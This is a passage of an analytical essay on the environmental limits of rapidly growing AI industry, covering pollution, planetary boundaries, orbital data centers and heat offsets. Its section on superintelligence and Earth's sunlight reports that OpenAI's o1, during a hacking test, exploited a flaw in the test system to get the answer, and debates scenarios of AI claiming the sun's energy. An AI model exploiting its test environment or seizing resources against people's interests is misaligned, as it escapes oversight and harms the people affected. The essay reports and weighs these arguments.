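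The local pollution is easier to notice. Some companies have installed their own gas turbines because a grid connection takes years. The best-known case is in Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI, now part of SpaceX, began running turbines without air permits in 2024. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the site, counted 35 turbines from the air and estimated that they could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. In July 2025 the county permitted 15 turbines with a total capacity of 247 megawatts, required pollution controls, and capped nitrogen oxide emissions at 87 tons a year, which is about a tenth of the earlier estimate per megawatt.

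Air measurements are less clear than the permit. Researchers at the University of Tennessee reported from satellite data that peak nitrogen dioxide levels right around the site had risen by 79%. City-commissioned tests over a couple of days in June 2025 found no pollutant at a dangerous level. Both could be right, since a short test can easily miss the worst hours, and a high peak is a poor guide to the average that people breathe.

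If turbines generating 100 TW of electricity emitted nitrogen oxides at the permitted rate, they would release about 35 million tons a year, perhaps a third of what people emit worldwide today. At the rates estimated for the uncontrolled turbines, they would release 300 to 500 million tons a year.

AI may also reduce emissions elsewhere. The IEA estimated in 2025 that electricity for data centers caused about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, rising to between 300 and 500 million by 2035. It also estimated that wide use of existing AI applications, in areas such as power grids, factories and transport, could cut energy-related emissions by about 5% by then. That is well over a billion tonnes, several times what data centers would emit. But the IEA saw little sign that companies were on course to adopt the applications that widely.

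Direct tests are rarer. In one, Google and American Airlines used AI forecasts on 70 flights to help pilots avoid air where heat-trapping contrails form. The flights left 54% less contrail but burned about 2% more fuel. In today's economy, such savings could plausibly outweigh the emissions from data centers. But AI can't save more than the rest of the economy emits, while an industry that builds copies of itself has no comparable limit on the emissions it adds.

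### Gases from chip-making

Chip factories use fluorinated gases to etch patterns into silicon and to clean the etching chambers. An electric discharge breaks the gas apart, and the freed fluorine reacts with the silicon and carries it away. Some of the gas passes through intact, and some of the fragments recombine into carbon tetrafluoride, one of the most stable gases that industry releases.

A tonne of carbon tetrafluoride traps as much heat over a century as 7,380 tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to *Why We Know It’s Fossil Fuels*. A tonne of sulphur hexafluoride, also used in electrical switchgear, traps as much as 25,200 tonnes of carbon dioxide. These numbers understate the long-term effect, because carbon tetrafluoride has a lifetime of 50,000 years and 99.8% of it is still in the air when the century ends.

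Electronics factories in the United States released fluorinated gases equivalent to roughly 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in the early 2020s, under a tenth of a percent of the country's greenhouse emissions. If their output grew a thousandfold with no better controls, that would rise to 5 billion tonnes a year, about as much carbon dioxide as the country emits by burning fossil fuels. Factories can destroy most of the gas in a burner or a second electric discharge before it leaves the building. An automated industry would have no technical reason to skip this step, but if a holder did skip it, everyone would be affected, and shutting the factories down later would not remove the gas already released.

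### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage skin, eyes and crops. The chlorofluorocarbons that people once used in refrigerators and spray cans are harmless near the ground because almost nothing there reacts with them. That is also why they survive long enough to reach the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks chlorine atoms off them, and two reactions follow:

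Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule. The second uses up a free oxygen atom that might have formed new ozone, and it frees the chlorine to start again. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction locks it into a stable compound. Over Antarctica, ice clouds release this chlorine in winter, and when sunlight returns in spring, the chlorine destroys so much ozone that a hole opens. Nitrous oxide feeds a similar cycle with nitrogen in place of chlorine.

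*Planetary Health Check 2025* (Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, 2025) puts average ozone at 285.7 Dobson units, a measure of the total ozone overhead, against a proposed minimum of 277. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to stop making the main chemicals that destroy it, but *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) reports that the recovery has slowed. Apart from rocket launches and satellite debris, the most likely new threats from fast industrial growth are nitrous oxide and chlorine solvents that the treaty doesn't restrict. A holder could replace most of these much more easily than it could replace energy.

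### How carbon dioxide makes the sea more acidic

About a quarter of the carbon dioxide that people emit dissolves in the sea. It reacts with water to form carbonic acid, which splits into a hydrogen ion and bicarbonate:

CO₂ + H₂O → H⁺ + HCO₃⁻

More hydrogen ions make the water more acidic. Most of them then combine with carbonate, which the water already contains:

H⁺ + CO₃²⁻ → HCO₃⁻

Corals, molluscs and some plankton need that carbonate to build shells and skeletons. Many of them use aragonite, a form of calcium carbonate, and oceanographers measure how easily it forms by its saturation state:

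Ω = [Ca²⁺] × [CO₃²⁻] ÷ K

The brackets stand for concentrations, and K is the value of their product at which aragonite neither grows nor dissolves. Bare shells dissolve when Ω is below 1, but Mongabay's *Inaugural Planetary Health Check finds ocean acidification on the brink* (2024) reports that some organisms come under stress when Ω falls below 3.

The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research puts the global average Ω of surface water at 2.84, down from about 3.6 before industry, and the high-risk threshold at 2.75. Carbon dioxide in the air rose from about 280 to 423 parts per million over the same period, so Ω fell by roughly 0.005 for each part per million. A year of 100 TW from coal would add 38 parts per million, of which perhaps 19 would stay in the air. That would lower Ω by about 0.1, enough to cross the threshold. Crossing it would take about a year and a half with gas at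 the same power, and around seven years at present emissions.

Surface water responds to the air within about a year but takes centuries to mix with the deep ocean, so the acid builds up where most sea life is. The desert company's fusion plants would cause none of this acidification. A heat ceiling would therefore restrict fusion and coal equally, even though their effects on the sea are very different.

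### Cooling water, mine waste and the seabed

Power stations and data centers often use water to remove their heat. A nuclear plant generating a gigawatt of electricity must remove about 2 gigawatts of heat. If it draws water from a river and returns it 10 °C warmer, it needs 48 cubic metres a second, about three quarters of the average flow of the Thames at London. Warmer water holds less oxygen, which harms fish. In hot summers the French power company EDF has to reduce output at some riverside reactors to keep the water within legal temperature limits.

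Evaporating the water takes much less of it, since each kilogram carries off about 2.45 million joules. But at the 1 °C heat ceiling the volumes become absurd:

6 × 10¹⁴ watts ÷ 2.45 × 10⁶ joules per kilogram ≈ 245,000 tonnes a second

The Amazon carries about 210,000 cubic metres of water per second. Water evaporated for cooling would condense and fall as rain within a couple of weeks, returning its heat to the air, so evaporation would not cool the planet. An industry this large would have to cool itself with seawater or by blowing air over radiators. Seawater cooling mostly harms the nearby coast, by warming the water and killing the eggs and larvae that pass through the pumps.

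Mining also does most of its damage locally. Copper ore is so poor that producing a tonne of metal takes around 200 tonnes of rock. At that rate, covering all the world's land with Binder's solar film would require mining more than a trillion tonnes of rock for the copper, about ten times the weight of everything people now mine and harvest in a year. Many metal ores contain sulphur, which forms sulphuric acid when air and rain reach the crushed rock. The acid carries dissolved metals into rivers, and this can continue for centuries after a mine closes. But mercury from smelters and small gold mines stays in the air for months, long enough to reach fish in oceans far from any mine.

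The deep seabed has metals too. Parts of the Pacific floor, four to six kilometres down, are covered with potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Collecting them means scraping up the top few centimetres of mud along with whatever lives in it, and the stirred-up mud drifts before it settles. Damage at the site would be close to permanent, because animals live on the lumps, which grow by only a few millimetres in a million years. The tracks of a test machine from 1979 were still visible more than four decades later. It is much less certain whether the damage would spread, because nobody has mined the deep sea at full scale.

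### Nine planetary boundaries

Johan Rockström and 28 other scientists proposed the planetary boundaries framework in 2009 to put all these pressures on one scale. They named nine processes that keep the planet in roughly the state it has had since farming began, and set a safe limit for most of them. The values here are from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's 2025 edition.

| Process | Measure | Boundary | Value |
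|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | carbon dioxide, parts per million | 350 | 423 |
| | human forcing, watts per square metre | 1 | 2.97 |
| Biosphere integrity | extinctions per million species a year | 10 | 100–1,000 |
| | share of natural plant growth that people take | 10% | 30% |
| Land use | forest left, share of original | at least 75% | 59% |
| Fresh water | land with disturbed river flow | 12.9% | 22.6% |
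| | land with disturbed soil moisture | 12.4% | 22.0% |
| Nutrients | mined phosphorus put on fields, million tonnes a year | 6.2 | 18.2 |
| | nitrogen fixed for farming, million tonnes a year | 62 | 165 |
| New chemicals and materials | share released without adequate safety tests | 0% | above 0% |
| Ocean acidification | aragonite saturation | at least 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Aerosols | difference in haze between hemispheres | 0.10 | 0.063 |
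| Ozone layer | Dobson units | at least 277 | 285.7 |

People have exceeded the first seven of the nine planetary boundaries. The count was three in 2009, and *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries* (2023) raised it to six. It reached seven in 2025 and was still seven in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check* (2026). Sangomla reports that four are now in the high-risk zone: climate, biosphere integrity, nutrients and new chemicals.

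*The Boundaries of the Planetary Boundary Framework* (Biermann and Kim, 2020) describes how the scientists chose the limits. For each process, they picked something measurable and set the boundary at what they judged a safe distance from a tipping point, if they thought there was one, or otherwise from dangerous levels. Where the evidence was uncertain, they took the lower value. They acknowledged that choosing a safe distance involves judging how much risk to accept, but they made that judgment without systematically consulting governments or the public.

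Researchers also revise the limits themselves. Mongabay reports that in the 2024 edition, the ocean's saturation was 2.80, above the boundary of 2.75 and therefore safe. A year later the figure was higher, at 2.84, but the ocean counted as having crossed the limit because the researchers had revised their estimate of preindustrial saturation and raised the boundary to 2.86. Globaia's *Planetary Boundaries* (2026) warns that a reading can change "because the science moved rather than because the planet did". The ocean is becoming more acidic, but the increase from six to seven crossed boundaries reflects the new estimate more than a change in the ocean that year.

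The sharpest criticism of the limits is that they may not correspond to anything in nature. Montoya, Donohue and Pimm (2018), in *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity*, argue that the limit on extinctions is arbitrary. When Polynesians settled Hawaii, they wiped out so many species that the worldwide extinction rate would have been exceptional for that decade, yet no global collapse followed. They also fear that a "safe" zone encourages people to use up nature until they reach the zone's edge. The Stockholm Resilience Centre replies in *A fundamental misrepresentation of the planetary boundaries framework* (2017) that a boundary is not a tipping point, and that the framework never claimed there was one for global biodiversity.

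The reply answers the charge of bad science, but without a threshold, an extinction rate of 11 is only slightly worse than one of 9, and the limit of 10 is a policy choice. Speed limits are also policy choices, and there is nothing wrong with setting a limit this way, but a holder could reasonably ask who made the choice.

Other critics object to adding up local problems and calling the total planetary. *A planetary boundary on freshwater use is misleading* makes this argument about water. Breakthrough Institute's *Planetary Boundaries* finds no global threshold for land use, biodiversity, nitrogen, fresh water, aerosols or chemical pollution, but accepts one for the climate and, in part, for ocean acidification, the ozone layer and phosphorus. Apart from phosphorus, the thresholds it accepts are close to those that residence and mixing times would suggest. Carbon dioxide and the gases that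 destroy ozone spread around the world, whereas draining a river mostly harms the people along it. The aerosol measure depends on poor mixing, because it compares the haze in two hemispheres that exchange few particles. That measure is within its limit, but Sangomla notes that South Asia exceeds a regional one.

Researchers are still proposing new planetary boundaries. A November 2026 study in *Science*, announced in Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Earth's frozen landscapes have been pushed beyond safe planetary limits* (2026), sets limits for land ice, sea ice, snow and permafrost at the edge of their natural range since the last ice age. Sea ice covered 16.5 million square kilometres in 2024, below the minimum of 19.8 million, according to Globaia. Zhu and Zhu propose a tenth boundary for the heat from AI. A separate boundary seems unnecessary, because the existing limit on forcing could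 include added heat directly and their threshold mostly measures greenhouse warming.

Counted that way, added heat would reach the forcing boundary of 1 watt per square metre at 510 TW on a planet with no other human forcing, a little below the 1 °C ceiling. Forcing from greenhouse gases is already almost three times the boundary.

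## Whether moving industry into space removes the conflict

All of these limits apply to industry on Earth, so a holder that wanted to keep growing could try building somewhere else. The hopeful argument has three steps:

1. Heat made in space need not reach Earth.
2. Space has far more sunlight and room than Earth does.
3. A holder that wants to become very large will therefore expand into space and leave Earth alone.

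Space has the sunlight that industry would need, and most of the heat produced there can stay there, though less than one might expect in the low orbits that companies now plan to use. The argument that industry would therefore leave Earth alone is much weaker.

### Cooling a computer in a vacuum

Space is cold, but a vacuum insulates well, because it contains no air or water to carry heat away. An orbital computer can lose heat only as infrared radiation, as Earth does. In most designs, a fluid carries heat from the chips to large panels that face away from the sun. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, gives the area these radiators need:

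A = P ÷ (ε η σ T⁴)

P is the heat in watts, T the radiator's absolute temperature, and σ the same constant as in Earth's energy balance. ε compares the surface with a perfect radiator, and η allows for whatever blocks its view of empty space. With values of 0.9 and 0.85, a radiator at 350 kelvin (77 °C) gives off 651 watts per square metre. For a gigawatt of heat:

10⁹ watts ÷ 651 watts per square metre ≈ 1.5 million square metres = 1.5 square kilometres

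This is a little optimistic, because a radiator near Earth also absorbs sunlight and infrared, and the spacecraft's own equipment produces heat too. Turyshev's base case needs 2,500 square metres of radiator per megawatt of computing, so a gigawatt would need 2.5 square kilometres of radiator, plus 5.6 square kilometres of solar panels. Running the radiator at 385 kelvin would cut its area by about a third, if the chips could tolerate that temperature.

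The engineering is possible, but the hardware is heavy. Turyshev puts a complete spacecraft at 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt of computing, or 34,000 to 59,000 tonnes for a gigawatt. At around 40 kilograms per kilowatt, a company could spend only $250 to $1,000 per kilogram on building and launching the spacecraft and still compete with data centers on the ground. Launch alone now costs 3.4 to 13.5 times that much on a Falcon 9 rocket. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes saving weight by spreading the chips over the solar panels, which would then double as radiators. Each satellite would supply 16 megawatts.

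Some computing would probably stay on the ground even if launches became cheap. Turyshev finds that orbit suits interactive services much less well than jobs that exchange little data with Earth, such as a long training run with its data already loaded.

### How much of the heat still reaches Earth

Some of the heat from computing in low orbit still reaches Earth, although Zhu and Zhu describe space as a "thermal quarantine zone" for it. From 700 kilometres up, Earth fills about 28% of the sky. A satellite that follows the line between day and night can keep its panels facing the sun and edge-on to Earth, but about 23% of the panels' heat still lands on the planet.

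That heat includes all the sunlight the solar cells fail to convert. In Turyshev's base case, the panels for one megawatt of computing absorb roughly 7 megawatts of sunlight, nearly all of which would have missed Earth. The added heat is then:

0.23 × 7 megawatts ≈ 1.6 megawatts

Such a satellite adds 1.6 watts of heat per watt of computing, about half as much as a fission plant supplying the same computer on the ground and three times as much as solar panels on ordinary land. By this estimate, the 1 °C ceiling would allow about 375 TW of computing in these orbits, far more than anyone plans. Satellites in other orbits spend part of their time between the sun and Earth, and their shade could cancel or even outweigh the heat they add.

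Moving industry far enough from Earth solves the waste heat problem. From geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres up, Earth fills only 0.6% of the sky, so it receives about that share of any heat radiated evenly in all directions. Power that a satellite beams down to Earth still counts in full against the ceiling on waste heat.

Zhu and Zhu also warn of a "heat debt" from the launch. SpaceX's Starship burns roughly 1,100 tonnes of methane to lift about 100 tonnes. If a satellite weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt of computing, its launch releases 22 billion joules per kilowatt, about as much heat as the computer gives off in eight months. A satellite on the day–night line would offset this in around six months if it replaced a nuclear-powered data center, but never if it replaced one running on ordinary solar panels, because the satellite adds more heat than the panels did.

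### Plans and filings in 2026

In January 2026, SpaceX applied to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centers. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes SpaceX calling the system a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses all the energy its star puts out.

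The FCC approved the plan, now called Starmind, on November 25, 2026. SpaceX had asked for an exemption from deployment deadlines, but *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that it must launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the fleet by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. The satellites would be 70 to 75 metres across and orbit at 500 to 1,002 kilometres, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) uses a figure of 100 kilowatts for an orbital data center. At that power, the full fleet of one million would draw 100 gigawatts, nearly twice the average draw of all the world's data centers in 2025 and half a percent of humanity's energy use.

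Nine companies have such plans, five of them American, and only SpaceX has FCC approval so far. *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations* (2026) lists applications that Blue Origin and Cowboy Space filed in March 2026. Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025, with two trial satellites due in early 2027. The same month, the start-up Starcloud launched a test satellite carrying a single Nvidia H100 chip.

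Amazon, a competitor, told the FCC that SpaceX's proposal was a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan" and would take "centuries", according to Slashdot's *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites* (2026). That estimate is probably too pessimistic, but the schedule is extreme. If SpaceX launched only the minimum required by each deadline, it would have to launch the last 500,000 satellites in two years, or nearly 700 a day. It has launched a little over 10,000 Starlink satellites since 2019.

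### Soot, chlorine and burnt-up satellites

Spaceflight is the only industry that regularly emits pollution in every layer of the atmosphere, as *Space Sustainability* (2026) points out. Rain doesn't wash soot out of the stratosphere, so it can stay there for years, absorbing sunlight. The Debrief reports a University College London estimate that rocket soot has about 500 times the climate effect of the same amount released at ground level. Solid-fuel rockets also release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Returning spacecraft heat the air enough to form nitrogen oxides, and their aluminium burns into fine alumina particles.

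The effects today are small. Ryan, Marais and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Rocket Launch and Space Debris Air Pollutant Emissions*, listed the emissions from every launch and re-entry in 2019 and fed them into a model of atmospheric chemistry. The model showed a drop in global ozone of about 0.01%, to which nitrogen oxides from re-entry and chlorine from solid fuel contributed equally. *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* (2025) modelled much faster growth and found a loss of 0.2 to 0.4%. The table compares the 2025 paper's ambitious scenario with the end of a decade of 5.6% annual growth in the simulations by Ryan and colleagues.

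| | Ryan and colleagues | *Near-future rocket launches* |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine, tonnes a year | 1,400 | 10,130 |
| Soot, tonnes a year | 800 | 4,250 |
| Fine alumina, tonnes a year | 2,500 | 2,910 |
| Nitrogen oxides, tonnes a year | 3,400 | 3,380, launches only |
| Loss of global ozone | 0.01% | 0.2–0.4% |

*Near-future rocket launches* attributes its larger ozone loss to emissions about ten times as high. Emissions can't explain the whole difference, because its chlorine is 7 times as high and its soot 5 times, while its ozone loss is 20 to 40 times as large. The two models must also differ in how the stratosphere responds, so either one's forecast could be wrong by a large factor. A third group, Maloney and colleagues, simulated 10,000 tonnes of soot a year and found that ozone over the northern hemisphere fell by up to 16 Dobson units, about 6% of the global average.

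The newest study, whose results came out in May 2026, focuses on satellite constellations. The UCL team started from an inventory of launches and re-entries in 2020–2022, projected annual growth of 28% for large constellations and under 20% for everything else, and ran a decade of these emissions through the same chemistry model that Ryan and colleagues used (Barker, 2025). Gizmodo's *The satellite industry boom is driving an untested geoengineering experiment, scientists warn* reports that constellations will cause nearly half of the space industry's effect on the climate by the end of the decade. Eloise Marais, who led the project, says in *SpaceX Starlink and other satellite megaconstellations are creating an unregulated geoengineering experiment* that by 2029 the pollutants will reach about a hundredth of the amount needed to cool the planet deliberately.

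These simulations assumed far fewer launches than Starmind would require. UCL researchers estimate that a million satellites would raise emissions from launches and re-entries to roughly 70 to 150 times current levels, according to a Reuters explainer in The Jerusalem Post, *What environmental impacts would a million SpaceX Starmind satellites have?* If soot rose in proportion from about 800 tonnes a year, it would reach 56,000 to 120,000 tonnes, or 6 to 12 times what Maloney and colleagues simulated. The same increase would take emissions from a hundredth of the amount needed for deliberate cooling to close to the full amount.

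Soot might rise less than that, because Starship burns methane, which probably produces less soot than the kerosene in most current rockets. SpaceX argues in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) that fully reusable rockets also reduce the pollution per tonne launched. But *Space Sustainability* notes that a reusable rocket carries extra propellant for its return and burns some of it in the highest layers of the atmosphere.

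Re-entry is harder to judge. *Global 3D rocket launch and re-entry air pollutant and CO2 emissions* reports that about 10% of the particles in the stratosphere already contain metals from spacecraft. Low-orbit satellites last around five years, so in a fleet of a million, 200,000 would re-enter each year. At 100 kilowatts each, they would weigh 0.7 to 1.2 million tonnes in total by Turyshev's figures. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* cites a simulation of 10,000 tonnes a year, in which the alumina changed the atmosphere in ways that weakened the springtime ozone hole. That result is very weak evidence about the effects of a hundred times as much.

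SpaceX says it will deploy slowly at first, measure what happens to the atmosphere, and adjust. It also cites studies done for the European Space Agency, which found that re-entry has negligible effects compared with other human activities. The FCC called concerns about re-entry "speculative" and ruled that launch emissions were outside its remit. The Federal Aviation Administration reviews the environmental effects of American launches. The farmer on another continent lives under the same ozone layer but has no say in either agency's decisions.

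### Crowded orbits

Low orbit is also a shared environment, and a fairly small one. SpaceX calculates that its satellites would occupy only 0.005% of the volume between 500 and 2,000 kilometres, but they would travel in dense lines. One planned ring at about 725 kilometres would hold 11,131 satellites. If evenly spaced, they would be 4 kilometres apart, and each would pass the same point about half a second after the one in front.

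This works as long as the satellites can steer. Hugh Lewis, a professor at the University of Birmingham, warns in the Reuters explainer that a 1% failure rate could leave thousands of dead satellites in orbit each year. At 500 kilometres, thin air drags a dead satellite down within years, but near 1,000 kilometres it can stay up for many centuries. A collision scatters fragments that cause further collisions, and enough collisions could make some orbits unusable for everyone, including other holders who wanted to move their industry off Earth. SpaceX replies that it has only one inactive satellite in orbit after more than 20,000 satellite-years of operation. That record is excellent, but it comes from lower orbits and a fleet a hundredth of the size.

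Orbital data centers would change the sky even for people who never use them. *Rings in the Sky* (2026) warns that they could become some of the most prominent structures visible at night. SpaceX aims to keep its satellites just too faint for most people to see, but it has not yet shown it can do this with satellites this large. Shading them wouldn't help infrared astronomers, because a satellite using 100 kilowatts must give off at least 100 kilowatts of heat.

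### Collectors around the sun

Farther from Earth, there is plenty of room and far more energy. Earth intercepts only about 0.45 billionths of the sun's output. Nachtrieb and Smith argue that continued growth would eventually lead industry to build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate collectors orbiting the sun. Smith works for Blue Origin, which has a commercial interest in the idea, but the arithmetic is simple. By their formula, energy use growing at 15% a year would equal all the sunlight reaching Earth after 60 years and the sun's entire output after 204.

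A swarm of solar collectors that large could make Earth uninhabitable even from far away. If collectors between Earth and the sun blocked 1% of Earth's sunlight and sent their own heat elsewhere, the planet would cool by about 2 °C, which is why engineers have considered building sunshades deliberately.

Collectors beyond Earth's orbit would block no sunlight, but they would warm the planet. A complete shell has to give off as much energy as it absorbs, so it heats up until its outer surface radiates the sun's whole output. The inner surface is equally hot and fills the space inside with infrared, which Earth absorbs over its whole surface. With R as the shell's distance from the sun in multiples of Earth's distance, the extra heat in watts per square metre is:

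Q = 1,361 ÷ R²

At Jupiter's distance, where R is 5.2, this gives 50 watts per square metre, close to the 60 at which Earth would start to lose its oceans. To keep the warming below 1 °C, the shell would have to be 34 times as far from the sun as Earth is, which is beyond Neptune's orbit.

A sparse swarm is much less dangerous, because most of its heat escapes through the gaps. At twice Earth's distance from the sun, collectors covering 0.7% of the sky would warm Earth by about 1 °C while gathering over a hundred billion times the energity humanity uses. Ian Marius Peters, who studies solar cells, similarly concluded in 2025 that a complete shell of solar cells would overheat Earth, but a partial one far enough out might warm it by only a few degrees. An owner who wanted to protect Earth could therefore do so and still have far more energy than humanity uses today.

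### Whether a superintelligence would spare Earth's sunlight

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, disputes the claim that superintelligent AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he compares asking the owner of a Dyson shell to leave a gap for Earth's sunlight to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77. That is the same fraction of Arnault's $170 billion as Earth's share is of the sun's output, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 merely because he can afford it.

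Yudkowsky then considers whether people could pay for the sunlight. A superintelligence could probably get more out of Earth's sunlight by using it directly than people could offer in return. Economists since David Ricardo have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but this assumes that both keep their land and workers whatever happens. Trade did not protect horses when cars replaced them, because their labour was sometimes worth less than their feed.

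The argument depends on at least one AI wanting ever more energy. Yudkowsky expects companies to build such systems because persistence is useful and profitable. His example is OpenAI's o1 model, which was taking a hacking test when the target program failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started the program itself and got the answer that way. He adds that even an unambitious AI might build an ambitious successor to do its work.

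The weak point in Yudkowsky's argument is that a superintelligence would give up very little by leaving Earth its sunlight. Arnault would refuse a random request for $77, but he would pay it to avoid a minor nuisance. Similarly, almost any reason to keep Earth habitable would be enough for a superintelligence to spare that sunlight. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued in online discussions that AI systems trained on human writing and behaviour might well care about people a tiny amount, and that this could be enough. Yudkowsky allows for this. He says the outcome in his example depends almost entirely on whether Arnault wants to spend the money, and he argues separately that AI developers don't know how to make an AI want to spare Earth.

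An AI that cared slightly about people might also keep them alive in a way they would dislike. Yudkowsky calculates that 800 gigawatts would keep eight billion human bodies running, so the AI could house people in sealed buildings without preserving the climate outside. Leaving a gap in the shell for sunlight to reach Earth would not be enough to protect the planet. If the shell were inside Earth's orbit, the rest of it would still send Earth about 340 watts per square metre of infrared, more than the sunlight Earth now absorbs. The owner would have to shield Earth or point the shell's heat elsewhere, which would mean giving up more than the sunlight alone, though probably still a very small part of the total.

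Trade looks more promising if there are several holders. Even if only one of them cared about Earth, it could pay the others to leave Earth's sunlight alone, and it could easily afford to because Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's output. This works only if the others keep their agreements and nobody can seize what they want. People also have more bargaining power early on, while they still own the land, mines and power stations that a growing industry needs, but they would need promises that held after that power was gone.

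Yudkowsky is right that the size of the solar system doesn't protect anyone by itself. But his argument doesn't show that Earth would lose its sunlight, because that depends on what the owners want and what others can make them do. Likewise, cheap orbital data centers would not give the desert company a reason to close its reactors, since it would run both if both were profitable.

### What industry must build on Earth first

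Even a holder determined to move its industry into space would have to launch the hardware from Earth. Suppose it wanted 600 TW of computing in space, equal to the heat ceiling on Earth. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, the hardware would weigh 24 billion tonnes and need 240 million Starship launches. If the launches were spread over ten years, burning their methane would release heat at an average of 42 TW, which is twice humanity's present energy use but well below the ceiling. The carbon dioxide would be a worse problem than the heat. Unless the holder made the methane from carbon already in the air, the launches would add about 730 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, enough for 0.3 °C of lasting warming. The launch rate would also be several thousand times what Starmind needs, with correspondingly more soot and ozone loss.

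Sending a small factory that could build copies of itself from lunar or asteroid rock would avoid most of this. A 1980 NASA study that Freitas helped edit sketched a 100-tonne lunar factory that would copy itself in a year. If such factories worked and kept doubling annually, their total mass would reach 24 billion tonnes after 28 years. Starting with 100,000 tonnes, about a thousand Starship loads, would shorten this to 18 years.

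Industry on Earth starts far ahead of industry in space. If it also doubled every year, it would grow from 20 TW to the ceiling in under five years, and by then the factories in space would have grown only about thirtyfold. Industry in space could catch up in time only if it grew much faster than industry on Earth, or if holders limited their growth on Earth while they waited. Any holder that did so alone would fall behind its rivals for a decade or more, while machines on Earth were still the quickest way to build the machines bound for space.

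## Whether a holder could cancel its own heating

The desert company might prefer to keep its reactors on Earth and undo their effect on the climate. Suppose it accepts a rule that whoever adds a watt of heat to the planet must remove a watt. For each watt its reactors add, it reflects a watt of sunlight or helps the planet radiate an extra watt to space. The company would then say its net heating is zero, so the farmer has no complaint and the 600 TW ceiling doesn't apply.

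Suppose the company adds 1 PW of heat. That is 1.96 watts per square metre, half the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and it would eventually warm the world by about 1.5 °C.

### Particles in the stratosphere

The best-studied way to offset this heating is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would release fine particles, or a gas that turns into them, around 20 kilometres up, where the particles would scatter some sunlight back to space. Volcanoes do the same thing: Mount Pinatubo put about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere in 1991, and the world had cooled by 0.3 to 0.5 °C by mid-1992.

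The particles last only a year or two, so the company would have to keep replacing them. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a review of the science, reports that in climate models, 1 °C of cooling takes 8 to 16 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. Offsetting 1.5 °C would take 12 to 24 million tonnes a year, or roughly a Pinatubo eruption every year. It might take more, because above 10 to 20 million tonnes a year the droplets grow larger, reflect less light for their weight and fall sooner. *Impacts of Sulfate Injection Geoengineering on Particulate Matter* (2026) draws on simulations with up to 53 million tonnes a year.

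Solid particles might work better if they didn't clump. Segev, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient dispersal of submicron solid particles for stratospheric aerosol injection*, blew silica powder through a jet of compressed air. When they coated the grains to repel water, 50–85% of the powder by weight came out as particles smaller than a micrometre, compared with 10% for uncoated grains. They estimate that a million tonnes a year would reflect 0.2 watts per square metre. To offset 1 PW, the company would need:

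1.96 ÷ 0.2 ≈ 10 million tonnes a year

It would also need about 500 aircraft, at their figure of 50 per million tonnes. Offsetting each kilowatt of added heat would take only 10 grams of silica a year.

Most of the team works for Stardust Labs, which is developing the technology commercially. The estimate leaves out uncertainty about how the particles spread and how the climate responds. The test equipment handles at most tens of kilograms an hour, while 10 million tonnes a year would require handling over a million kilograms an hour. No mass-produced aircraft can carry heavy loads that high over the tropics. These look like problems a very large industry could solve.

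*Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* (2018) objects that running such a programme might require more power, but for particles the added heat would be negligible. Even if making and lifting a kilogram of silica took as much energy as burning 10 kilograms of jet fuel, the programme would add about 0.14 TW of heat, less than a seven-thousandth of the heating it offset.

### Clouds, white surfaces and hot panels

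Ships could spray sea salt into low clouds over the ocean. The salt makes cloud droplets smaller and more numerous, so the clouds reflect more light. In three climate model simulations of the same scheme, each million tonnes of salt a year produced between 0.04 and 0.7 watts per square metre of cooling, so offsetting 1 PW might take anywhere from 3 million to 50 million tonnes a year. The Royal Society adds that extra particles sometimes darken a cloud, and that spraying would need far more energy than is practical today.

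Brightening the ground is simpler but takes a lot of land. Hamwey estimates in *Active Amplification of the Terrestrial Albedo to Mitigate Climate Change* that lighter settlements and grasslands could offset at most 0.76 watts per square metre, or about 0.4 PW. If the company raised the albedo of sunny ground by 0.5, and 60% of the extra reflected light escaped to space, it would need to whiten about 17 million square kilometres, the area of Russia. White surfaces are more useful to owners of solar farms, who usually have less heat to offset. *Thermal emissions and climate change* (2008) calculates that the white area could be about a tenth of the panel area if the panels were 50% efficient.

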